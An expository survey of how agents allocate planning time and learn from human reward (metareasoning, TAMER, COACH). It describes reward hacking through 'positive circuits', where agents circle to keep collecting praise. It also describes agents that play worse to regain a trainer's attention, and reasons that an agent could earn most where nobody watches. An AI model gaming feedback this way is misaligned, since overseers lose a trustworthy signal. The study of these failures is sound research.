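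Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how a language model should divide a fixed number of attempts at mathematics problems. The total is the number of problems in each update, times the attempts per problem and the number of updates, so more attempts per problem leave fewer updates. As in Go, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the total. On the easier problems, it levelled off at 512, though the researchers tried up to 2,048. On hard problems it levelled off sooner, because the model gained little from repeated attempts at problems it almost never solved. The comparison with planning is loose, because the model learns from these separate attempts but doesn't use them to choose its next action.

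### What an observer could do with the curve

To find the best budget by rating the program's performance, an observer has to compare programs that spent the same total time training with different budgets, because the peak appears only in that comparison. An observer who only varied the budget of one trained program would keep raising it. When Braun kept the network fixed, the program's score against the same opponent rose from 0.318 with 200 traces to 0.748 with 1,600.

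The following numbers are invented to show how such a comparison might go. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of the budget, so that x is 3 for 8 traces and 5 for 32, and let the true score of the trained program be

100 − 4(x − 5)²

The best budget is then 32, with a score of 100. A budget of 16 or 64 scores 96, and a budget of 8 or 128 scores 84.

The ratings vary by chance around the true score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The observer wants at most a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two budgets that are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of independent ratings per budget is

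2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / d²

where d is the true difference in score. Between 8 and 32 traces, d is 16, so the observer needs about 7 ratings for each. Between 16 and 32, d is only 4, and the number rises to about 98. A difference a quarter as large takes 16 times as many ratings. With only three ratings per budget, the observer would have no better than an even chance of telling 8 from 32.

These ratings may take a lot of computing time to collect. If most of the variation comes from luck during training, asking more people to rate the same trained program won't help, and each rating needs a new training run. With the time Moerland and colleagues allowed for RaceCar, 98 runs for each of two budgets would take 882 hours, or about 37 days on one machine. Since choosing wrongly between 16 and 32 loses only 4 points, the observer could sensibly rule out 8 and stop there.

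Comparing budgets far from the peak would take fewer ratings. If the best budget is 32, 8 and 128 get the same score. If the curve shifts so that the best budget is 16, 8 scores 96 and 128 scores 64. A difference of 32 points takes only about two ratings per budget to detect. This works only if the observer already knows the curve's shape, and real curves may not be symmetrical. In the results for small-board Go with a total of 800 million, the win rate fell much faster below 4 traces than above 16. Still, it makes sense to fit a curve to all the results instead of comparing neighbouring budgets. Braun found such comparisons noisy and trusted the overall trend more.

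### A rater who dislikes waiting

Now suppose the rater also deducts w points each time the budget doubles, because the program takes longer to move. The average rating becomes

100 − 4(x − 5)² − wx

This is highest where its slope, −8(x − 5) − w, is zero, so the rater's preferred x is 5 − w/8. If w is 16, the preferred x is 3, which means a budget of 8.

| Traces per move | True score | Average rating if w is 16 |
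|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 32 |
| 8 | 84 | 36 |
| 16 | 96 | 32 |
| 32 | 100 | 20 |
| 64 | 96 | 0 |

An observer who follows these ratings will choose 8 traces over 32 and lose 16 points of true score. More ratings won't fix this, because averaging removes only the random variation. The ratings put 8 traces ahead by 16 points, so about seven ratings per budget are enough to make the wrong conclusion look well supported, and a hundred would make it look certain.

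The true score falls by w²/16, so smaller deductions do much less harm. If w is 8, the observer chooses 16 traces and loses 4 points. If w is 4, the rater scores 16 and 32 traces equally on average, so no number of ratings will show which is better.

Whether the deduction is a mistake depends on what the observer wants to know. It is a mistake if the question is which budget makes the best use of a fixed training time, because long searches leave the program with less training and the true score already reflects this. A rater who also takes off points for slowness penalizes the program twice for the same loss.

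The wait matters if someone has to sit through it after training, as a chatbot's user does, or if the world keeps changing while the program plans. In the CartPole experiment, the simulation paused until the program acted, but a physical pole could fall during the search. The true score above doesn't account for these effects of waiting, so in these cases the rater supplies information that the observer needs.

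Even then, the size of the deduction may be wrong. Waiting time grows with the number of traces, but this rater takes off the same 16 points for going from 4 traces to 8 as for going from 32 to 64, which adds eight times as much waiting. Suppose the right deduction for waiting is half a point per trace. After subtracting it, 8 traces score 80 points, 16 score 88 and 32 score 84. The best number of traces is then 16, so the rater was right to want fewer than 32 but wanted too few.

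The observer can collect the two judgements separately. One group of raters could watch recordings with the pauses cut out and judge only how well the program performs. Another group could say how much the pauses bother them. If the preferred budget differs between the edited and unedited recordings, the pauses are probably the reason, and the observer can decide how much weight to give them.

The program can use different search lengths in training and in play, so a complaint about waiting also doesn't mean that it should train with shorter searches. Braun's program never used more than 800 traces per move in training, but played its strongest matches with 100,000. A program could also train with 32 traces and use fewer when a person is waiting, though it would play less well. More training can make up for shorter searches. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found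 that in Hex, ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much search during play.

The same number of traces can also take less time. When Braun's program ran 16 traces at once instead of one after another, matches with 1,000 traces per move took about an eleventh of the time, and the loss of strength was too small to measure reliably. But with only 100 traces per move, running 16 at once lowered the program's strength by about 235 points on the chess rating scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. Traces that run at the same time start without each other's results, and a short search has less chance to correct the resulting mistakes.

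In all these remedies, someone still fixes the program's budget in advance. Moerland and colleagues suggested adjusting the budget from move to move, perhaps according to how uncertain the plan still is. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trains agents to set their own planning budgets while the environment keeps changing.

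## Agents that learn for themselves when to plan

If the parcel robot could decide for itself how long to plan, it might drive off at once on an ordinary day and stop to think only when something had changed. An observer would no longer have to correct its planning time, but the robot would need a way to estimate whether more thinking is worth the time. Researchers have worked on this problem, called metareasoning, since the 1960s.

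### The value of one more thought

The value of computation is the expected improvement in an agent's decision from further computation, minus the cost. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, treat thinking as a decision problem of its own. At each step, the agent either performs a computation, which changes its beliefs and costs λ, or stops and takes the action that looks best. If U(b) is the reward it expects from stopping with beliefs b, the value of a computation c is

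VOC(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − λ × E[N]

Here E means the expected value, b′ is what the agent will believe when it stops, and N is the number of computations it will have performed by then. The formula assumes that the agent starts with c and then continues optimally. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value.

The simplest test is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a share price will rise. The agent earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. Each thought works like a rough simulation that comes out as yes or no. At first the agent doesn't know how often the result will be yes, so it treats every rate as equally likely. After y results of yes and n of no, it gives yes a probability of (y + 1)/(y + n + 2).

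Without thinking, the agent has an even chance of being right, and its expected reward is 0. After one thought, the answer it favours has a probability of 2/3, so the expected reward is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A second thought has a 2/3 chance of agreeing with the first, which raises the expected reward to 1/2, and a 1/3 chance of disagreeing, which brings it back to 0. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as after one thought.

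So a second thought is worthless if the agent has to stop there. But it could break a tie with a third thought, which would give an expected reward of 1/5. Ties happen a third of the time, so this plan adds 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15, or about 0.067. It always costs one thought and costs another a third of the time, which makes 4λ/3 on average. If λ is 0.03, the cost is 0.04, and the value of the second thought is at least 0.027. (It is slightly higher, because the agent may also continue after the third.)

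The best policy depends on the price of a thought:

| Price of a thought (λ) | Best policy |
|---|---|
| More than 1/3 | Answer at once |
| Between 1/20 and 1/3 | Think once, then answer |
| Less than 1/20 | Think at least twice, and again if the results are tied |

### Why agents have to approximate

An agent that looks only one thought ahead would see no gain from a second thought, so it would stop after the first, however little time thinking took. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that such an agent can stop too early but never keeps thinking when the best policy would stop.

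They also proved that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the reward deducted for each computation. In the example, the most the agent could learn is the exact rate at which its simulations come out as yes, which would raise its expected reward from 0 to 1/2. If each computation deducts 0.03, the agent should perform no more than about 17 on average. A single deliberation can go on for longer if the evidence keeps cancelling out, and even an optimal agent may then lose more reward by deliberating than the decision is worth.

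Working out the best policy is easy for one yes-or-no question but quickly becomes hard beyond that. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a newspaper company that has a few hours of computing time each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it saves the most by spending three on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should instead spend all six on the third.

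They proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of cities grows. This holds even if the company can predict exactly how much each hour of computing will save. The problem can be solved quickly if each extra hour always saves less than the one before, but the benefits of thinking often don't follow that pattern. In the yes-or-no question, the second thought was useful only when combined with the third.

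Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, showed that for an agent that alternates between planning and acting, finding the best moments to plan is only moderately harder than the planning itself. But it still takes more computation than the planning, so the agent also has to decide how long to spend on it, which raises the same question one level higher. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, concludes that an agent with a good planner would often do better with no metareasoning than with perfect metareasoning. It would find the same solution with less computation, though a little metareasoning can work better than either.

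Callaway and colleagues therefore had their agent learn to approximate the benefit of thinking, which lies between the benefit of one more thought and that of perfect information. Both are fairly easy to compute, and the agent learned by trial and error how to weight them against the penalty for thinking. On the yes-or-no question, its results were at most 5.19% below the optimum, and on average 20.3% better than those of an agent that looked one thought ahead.

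### A fast habit and a slow planner

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained agents to choose between planning and acting from habit throughout a whole task. Each agent has three parts:

- The reactive policy is a set of four neural networks that look at the situation and propose a move immediately. They learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks and may do badly on the rest.
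- The planner searches for a good sequence of moves with a standard route-finding method called A*. It can make a short, medium or long plan, and the agent carries out the whole plan before it decides again.
- The meta-policy decides before each move or plan which of the other two to use. It learned this by reinforcement learning.

The meta-policy relies on an uncertainty score, which measures how much the four networks disagree with one another or spread their probability across different actions. If all four give turning left a probability of 100%, the score is 0. If two give 100% to left and two give 100% to right, it is about 0.69. A high score suggests an unfamiliar situation, in which the reactive policy is likely to make mistakes. The meta-policy also receives the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, and it keeps its last four observations. It doesn't receive the situation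 itself, because it might then be as unreliable in unfamiliar places as the reactive policy.

Every move takes one unit of time, and planning takes an extra α units for each move in the plan. Labiosa and Hanna set α to 0.5, so a ten-move plan takes 15 units, 5 for planning and 10 for moving. If the reactive policy would reach the same place in 10 moves, planning wastes 5 units, but if it would need 30 moves, planning saves 15.

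The experiments used five tasks. In Box Push, the agent pushes three boxes onto marked squares and can ruin the task by pushing one into the wrong corner. In DoorKey, it fetches a key and unlocks a door. In Fetch, it moves a robot arm around obstacles. In Maze and Navigation, it finds its way to a goal. The table shows the average number of time units used, including planning, so lower is better.

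| Task | Learned choice | Always react | Always short plans | Always medium plans | Always long plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 24.3 | 133.0 | 306.1 | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| DoorKey | 25.1 | 135.2 | 126.7 | 27.2 | 32.0 |
| Fetch | 12.2 | 132.4 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 |

The learned choice had the lowest cost in every task. Its advantage was small in DoorKey and Navigation, so an observer who set the best fixed plan length there would have done almost as well. In Box Push and Fetch, even the best fixed choice had about twice the cost of the learned one. Short plans did very badly in Box Push, where the agent incurred the cost of planning but didn't look far enough ahead to find a solution.

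Without the uncertainty score, the average cost over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8, mostly because of Box Push. Without the record of earlier observations, it rose to 43.5, perhaps because the agent could no longer tell whether it was making progress.

When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the agents planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. Labiosa and Hanna infer that the agents had learned when to plan but not how long to plan for.

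### Planning until the habit is good enough

The reactive policy was fixed in these tests, so the agents divided their time only between planning and acting. In another experiment, on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's moves. In all three tasks, the agents gradually stopped planning and came to rely entirely on the reactive policy.

The agents planned when the uncertainty score was high, which was also when the reactive policy most needed examples. As the policy learned from those examples, the outputs of the four networks converged, the score fell, and planning was no longer worth the time it took. Planning supplied the material to learn from, so it did not compete with learning. The Lund agent had depended on its deductions in a similar way. But the meta-policy chose to plan because planning saved time on the task at hand, not in order to learn,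 and the learning was a by-product.

This works only if the plans are good. Labiosa and Hanna gave the planner a perfect model of each task, and nothing in the world changed while it planned. If the planner's map instead omitted a locked door, all four networks would learn to drive to that door. Their outputs would match, so the uncertainty score would be low, and the agent would stop planning and keep making the same mistake.

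### When the world charges for time

Labiosa and Hanna had to add a penalty for planning because their simulated worlds waited for the agent. *Finding the Time to Think* uses no such penalty because its agents play versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that continue while the agent searches. A small network chooses whether to search for one, two, three or four frames, and a quick reflex policy controls the moves in the meantime. If the agent thinks for too long, it loses points because the ghosts have moved or the Tetris piece has fallen.

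The learned choice beat every fixed budget. It scored 2,370 in Pac-Man, compared with 2,149 for the best fixed budget, and 45.6 in Tetris, compared with 27.6. It also beat the fixed budgets in Snake and in timed versions of Hex and Go, where thinking used up the player's time.

Whether the agents learned to plan longer in danger depended on the game. In Pac-Man, they reacted at once when a ghost was close and planned longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, they moved quickly on a nearly empty board and searched longer on a crowded one. An observer could hardly have set these planning times by hand, because the agent had to choose again every few frames.

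### Language models and a shared budget

Language models don't necessarily acquire this skill from ordinary training. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one limit on total reasoning per exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth and could answer in any order.

The models mostly started at the top and worked down. On the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.48, so later questions got much less. The correlation between points and effort was only 0.11. The five smaller open models seriously attempted 4 questions out of 5 on the short exams, but only about 8 out of 20 on the long ones. When Fan and colleagues told the models to plan their time, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour the questions worth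 more points. The study didn't include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) first taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and whether it was worth attempting, then trained them by reinforcement learning with a strict limit on total reasoning. Under tight limits, this improved mathematics scores by up to 417% over the best alternative method for the same underlying model. A relative gain this large probably started from a low score. The trained models could skip problems but still took them in a fixed order.

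*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) instead gives decisions about thinking to a separate controller, which reviews what the agent has found so far, proposes several next steps, judges which is worth the effort and assigns the work. The controller is a language model that makes these judgements in words instead of calculating a value of computation. In a test of rebuilding software with the model GPT-5.5, the agent passed 71.5% of checks on average, compared with 63.7% for a version that chose each step in a single call and 58.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

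The controller's own calls counted towards the limit, and when the limit was small, this overhead sometimes made the results worse, which is consistent with Sezener's argument. The agent decided how to use its calls and could stop early, but the researchers set the limit, which was 1,200 model calls for the software test.

### How people learn how much to plan

People face the same problem. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2021) tested whether they learn to solve it from a score. The researchers recruited 208 people online to steer a spider through a web and collect the points at each stop. The points were hidden, but before moving, participants could click on a stop to reveal its points for a fee. The researchers counted each click as a unit of planning.

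Each person played 35 rounds in one of four conditions. Each click deducted either 1 point or 5. In the high-stakes conditions, a stop was worth between −1,000 and 100 points, so one careless move could lose 1,000 points. In the low-stakes conditions, a stop was worth between −6 and 6. The score on the screen changed after every click and move, and participants earned a bonus of 0.2 cents per point. The analysis left out 15 people who never clicked.

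| Average clicks per round | Click costs 1 | Click costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 5.69 | 5.58 |
| Low stakes | 2.59 | 0.64 |

Over the 35 rounds, the number of clicks rose when the stakes were high and fell when they were low. The number of points deducted per click made a large difference at low stakes but no significant difference at high stakes, where even 5 points was little compared with a possible loss of 1,000. This is broadly how people would plan if they followed the value of computation, and He and colleagues didn't have to tell anyone to plan more or less.

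So people can learn how much to plan from a score, at least under favourable conditions. The participants played many similar rounds and saw the cost of each click separately from the route's result. The parcel robot's two-star rating, by contrast, combines the result and the wait in one number and may come only once. The study also didn't compare the score with advice from an observer. A click reveals a fact the participant couldn't have deduced, so it resembles trying a door more than studying a map.

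Some people didn't improve, and planned less over time when the stakes were high or more when they were low. In the condition with low stakes and cheap clicks, these people seem to have changed their strategy too sharply after each round and overshot, based on a model fitted to their behaviour. He and Lieder (2023), in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, later fitted 86 models to 382 participants from this experiment and a related one. For about a third of the participants, a model with no learning best explained their behaviour.

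### What remains for a human observer

The real-time games are the strongest argument that an agent doesn't need an observer to correct its planning time. The agent adjusts its budget many times a minute, using information about its own search that an observer can't see. It can practise on far more games than anyone could rate. It also has no reason to share a rater's dislike of waiting, because a delay counts against it only if the delay loses it points. If an observer can only set one fixed budget, even the best setting scores lower than the agent's own choices.

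But the agent still adjusts its planning to suit a reward that someone chose. In Pac-Man, the game's designers decided what earns points and how fast the ghosts move. Outside games, a delay often doesn't reduce the agent's reward unless someone includes a penalty for it.

That person has to choose α, the penalty for planning, and the agent can't discover from its own experience that the choice is wrong. Suppose the reactive policy needs 18 moves to cover what a plan would cover in 10. If α is 0.5, planning brings the total penalty to 15, against 18 for reacting, so the agent plans. If α is 1, planning brings it to 20, so the agent reacts. Both agents get the best possible score for their value of α. Labiosa and Hanna chose 0.5 so that the penalty would be neither prohibitive nor negligible, which is sensible for an experiment but doesn't show how much anyone values a minute.

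An observer can also notice mistakes that don't show up in the agent's uncertainty score. Someone who sees the robot drive to the same locked door every evening knows that its map is wrong, even if its uncertainty score is low.

The observer therefore has less reason to adjust the planning budget directly and more reason to check the reward, the penalty for time and the agent's beliefs. In timed chess, the rules already fix the reward and the clock, so the observer may have little left to check. For the parcel robot, only the people waiting for parcels know how much a delay bothers them, and they may disagree.

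## People as the source of reward

If nobody knows in advance how much a delay should count against a robot, the people waiting for it could supply the reward. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes its actions as it works, and the agent learns from these signals. This person, usually called the trainer, only needs to recognise good behaviour and doesn't have to write a program or be able to do the task.

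The trainers in the experiments below gave process feedback, because they judged individual actions as well as results. Their feedback changed what the agents learned to do, but not how long the agents planned. However, how an agent planned greatly affected how it used the feedback. For example, an agent that looked far enough ahead could learn from a trainer's praise to avoid the goal.

### Predicting a trainer's approval

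*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer has one key for approval and one for disapproval. A TAMER agent takes whichever action it expects the trainer to approve of most right now, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner would try to collect as much approval as possible over time.

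This is less short-sighted than it sounds, because the trainer has already looked ahead. The trainer approves when the parcel robot turns towards the lift, knowing that the lift goes to the third floor, so the robot doesn't have to work that out itself.

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step. If not, it skips to step 3.
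2. It compares the feedback with what it had predicted, and adjusts its model to reduce the difference.
3. It looks at the current situation and predicts the approval for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the first experiments, the model was a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe the situation and the action. In Tetris, for example, the features describe how placing a piece would change the board. If h is the feedback, f the features and w their weights, the adjustment in step 2 is

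new w = w + step size × (h − predicted h) × f

The agent never tries an action just to see what happens. If the trainer keeps punishing the action with the highest predicted reward, that prediction eventually drops below the prediction for another action, and the agent switches. This works well if the trainer knows which actions are good, but the agent may never discover a good action that the trainer hasn't thought of.

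Feedback also arrives late, because people need time to react. This hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second. But in Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Moerland and colleagues also used, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone divided the credit from each key press among recent actions. They assumed the trainer was reacting to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

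Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. The closest earlier method in the comparison cleared 5 lines by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other programs cleared far more lines without a trainer when they had enough time. One cleared nothing in its first 500 games but 586,103 lines per game after 3,000.

In Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents that initially did better than Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method. After five attempts at the hill, a version of Sarsa tuned for longer training had caught up. Agents with the five best trainers beat Sarsa throughout, while those with the five worst ended up somewhat behind it. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

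### Why looking further ahead can backfire

How far ahead an agent looks depends on its discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90%, and one two steps later for 81%. TAMER uses 0, so only the present step counts. An agent's discount factor is separate from its planning budget.

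Designers who program the reward rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that earlier projects with human trainers had all discounted future reward more heavily than usual, mostly with factors between 0.7 and 0.9. One project had used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% as much as an immediate one.

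Knox and Stone had already suggested a reason in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*: people praise more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even trainers whose Tetris agents could barely clear a line were positive on balance.

Suppose the parcel robot is five steps from its goal. The trainer gives it 1 point for each step towards the goal, and the task ends when it arrives. The robot could also walk in a circle, for which a lenient trainer gives it an average of 0.5 points per step, because some of those steps look like progress. If γ is the discount factor, walking to the goal is worth

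1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ)

and circling for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Circling is therefore better whenever γ⁵ is greater than 0.5, which means a discount factor above about 0.87.

| Discount factor | Walking to the goal | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.90 | 50.00 |

Suppose a trainer gives a robot points as it carries a parcel, consistently giving more for right steps than for wrong ones. The robot adds up the points correctly but goes in circles and never delivers the parcel, because arriving would end the points. Knox and Stone call such circles positive circuits. They are a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the feedback signal without doing what it was meant to reward.

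A bonus for reaching the goal would have to be very large to outweigh circling. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last step would need to earn about 48 points instead of 1. A more generous trainer makes the problem worse. If every step earns an extra point, the goal route gives 2 points per step and the circle gives 1.5, and circling becomes the better choice once the discount factor reaches about 0.76.

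To test this with real trainers, Knox and Stone built a version of TAMER that plans. It predicts approval as before, but treats the predictions as rewards and uses a perfect map of the task to find the route that earns the most reward. They recruited people online to train a simulated robot to find water on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each robot had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

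The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots learned to reach the water reliably. Of the 42 trainers in the analysis, 35 gave feedback that made at least one circuit of moves rewarding overall, so a robot with a discount factor of 1 would have repeated it forever. Most trainers of the robots with factors of 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment than reward, apparently because their robots didn't respond well to praise. One trainer whose robot had a factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

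Knox and Stone also reused models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' approval. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, the agent with a factor of 1 collected more predicted approval per attempt than the agent with a factor of 0. The trainers had taught short-sighted agents and might have responded differently to far-sighted ones. The grid experiment doesn't have this weakness.

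### Removing the penalty for finishing

The simplest remedy is to keep the agent short-sighted, as TAMER does, but then the trainer has to teach it every step. A short-sighted robot learns which moves people like but not where they want it to go, so it may not find another way there if someone blocks the usual corridor.

A trainer could instead give only punishment, so that the robot ends the task quickly to avoid more. Knox and Stone rejected this as a general solution because it works only if every possible ending is a good one. A robot that can also end the task by falling down a pit may choose the pit if it is closer than the goal.

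Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, tried a third remedy. When the robot reached the water, they returned it to the start and let it keep collecting reward as if the task had not ended. In the example above, the goal route then earns 1 point per step forever instead of stopping after five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal route is worth 100 points and the circle is worth 50. The goal route is worth more at every discount factor below 1. How generous the trainer is overall no longer matters either, because an extra point per step adds the same amount to both routes.

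They repeated the grid experiment in this form and analyzed data from 107 trainers. Robots with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 now did about equally well, and the 0.99 group had the highest share of robots that reached the water all five times.

Some of the far-sighted robots had also learned enough about the goal from approval alone to plan a route that nobody had taught them. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained robots from each of ten squares off the best path. Of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. Then they blocked the best path just before the water. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 robots with a factor of 0.9, 1 of 12 with a factor of 1, and none of those with lower factors. The discount factor may not explain all of these differences, because some robots may have seen more of the grid during training than others.

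### More thorough planning on the same feedback

On a grid of 30 squares, the robot could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. Larger tasks have far too many situations for this, so Knox and Stone also tested a planner that simulated 40-step routes from the robot's current square. This planner spent most of its computation on nearby squares.

This planner did much worse when the task never ended. The typical robot took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for robots that recalculated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that the trainers' generosity was again the cause. Every square started with a value of 0, and praise raised the values of familiar squares above those of unexplored ones, so the robot stayed near the familiar squares.

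The result reversed in another experiment, described in Knox and Stone's 2014 article. They added a pit closer to the start than the water, and ended the task when the robot reached either one. The less thorough planner did better, and significantly more of its robots reached the water at least ten times. Knox and Stone think it was less likely to find the positive circuits. The groups had only 14 to 16 trainers each, but the explanation makes sense, because if walking in circles earns the most reward, a better planner will find the circle more reliably.

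Such a robot wanders because of how it adds up the feedback, so an observer would be wrong to respond by giving it more time to think. The best results in this experiment came from thorough planning on a task that never ended. For practical applications, where thorough planning is seldom possible, Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning.

### What a trainer's silence means

A programmed reward arrives at every step, but people stop giving feedback. Most of the people who trained a Tetris agent in 2009 had given up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make it play any better. The agent couldn't tell whether a trainer had stopped pressing keys for this reason, because they were fully satisfied, or because they had stepped away.

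For this reason, TAMER's first version didn't update its model when the trainer was silent. The robots on the grid did update theirs, counting silence as feedback of 0. This is risky if the trainer stops praising an action because the robot has mastered it. Suppose the robot predicts 1 point for the action, and each silent step moves the prediction a fifth of the way to 0. After five silent steps, the prediction has fallen to 0.33, and a worse action may have a higher prediction.

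*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested whether an agent could win back a trainer's attention by playing worse. Seventy-nine students trained Tetris agents in three groups. In the first, the agent always made the move with the highest predicted approval. In the second, the agent was more likely to make bad moves when its trainer gave feedback less often. In the third, the agent also made bad moves, but based on the feedback record of a trainer in the second group rather than its own trainer's.

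Across all trainers, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at the 36 trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, since a deliberately bad move hardly stands out when all the moves are bad. Among these, the trainers whose agents responded to inattention gave the most feedback. However, the difference between these 10 trainers and the 16 with well-behaved agents was only marginally significant.

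Across all trainers, agents that always made their best move learned to clear significantly more lines than agents that also made bad moves. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on poor moves doesn't help an agent choose between good ones, or that frustrated trainers gave worse feedback.

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues looked for ways for agents to attract feedback without doing the task badly. Their agents showed the trainer how confident they were or how well they had done so far. According to Knox and Stone, this changed both the amount of feedback and the agents' performance.

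If engaged trainers do respond more to bad moves, their silence is some evidence that a move was good, but it becomes much weaker once some trainers have stopped watching. Suppose an attentive trainer comments on 80% of bad moves and 60% of good ones. Silence then follows 20% of bad moves and 40% of good ones, so it is twice as likely after a good move. If half the trainers have left the room, silence follows 60% of bad moves and 70% of good ones, which tells the agent almost nothing. (These percentages are invented.)

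An agent that treats silence as satisfaction would therefore get its highest reward from people who aren't watching. If it also looks far ahead, the problem of positive circuits returns in a worse form, because the agent could walk in circles where nobody in the building is looking and earn approval at every step for as long as it kept walking. And if recipients have become resigned to a robot that stands still for two minutes before each delivery, the agent would take their silence as approval of the delay.

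### Feedback as a comment on current behaviour

TAMER assumes that a trainer has a fairly stable opinion of each action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this opinion depends on what the agent was doing before. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The "bad" dog walked straight through the green, the "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and the "good" dog took the shortest permitted path.

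Each participant saw one of these behaviours twice. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how people rated the first step of the detour on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The average rating was 9.8 among people who had seen the bad dog, −10.8 among those who had seen the good dog, and −18.3 among those who had already seen the detour twice.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

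advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent currently does

Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of 5 for a dog that always takes the bad route, so it deserves praise, and an advantage of −5 for a dog that always takes the best route. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage is 0, so the formula predicts no reaction, but people marked these dogs down to −18.3. The advantage function correctly predicts that feedback depends on the dog's earlier behaviour, but people also seem to expect a learner to improve, and may punish it for staying the same.

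Many reinforcement learning programs have one component that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates whether each action turned out better than expected. Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) replaces the critic with a human trainer. Positive feedback makes the action more likely in similar situations, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. If the feedback matches the advantage function, the behaviour converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

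A trainer's silence is less of a problem for this method. As the agent adopts a good action, the action's advantage shrinks to 0, so the formula fits a trainer who gradually stops praising it. If the trainer has just stopped paying attention, the agent doesn't improve, but it doesn't unlearn anything.

COACH doesn't plan or add up future feedback, so it can't build up a large total by repeating a circle of mildly praised steps. But it can apply praise to a long stretch of past behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. With +1, an action one second before the one the trainer was reacting to received about a fifth of the full weight. With +4, even an action a minute earlier received more than 80%. The trainer could therefore use a ball to lure the robot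 to a cylinder and then reward the whole journey with one press.

The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several steps, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

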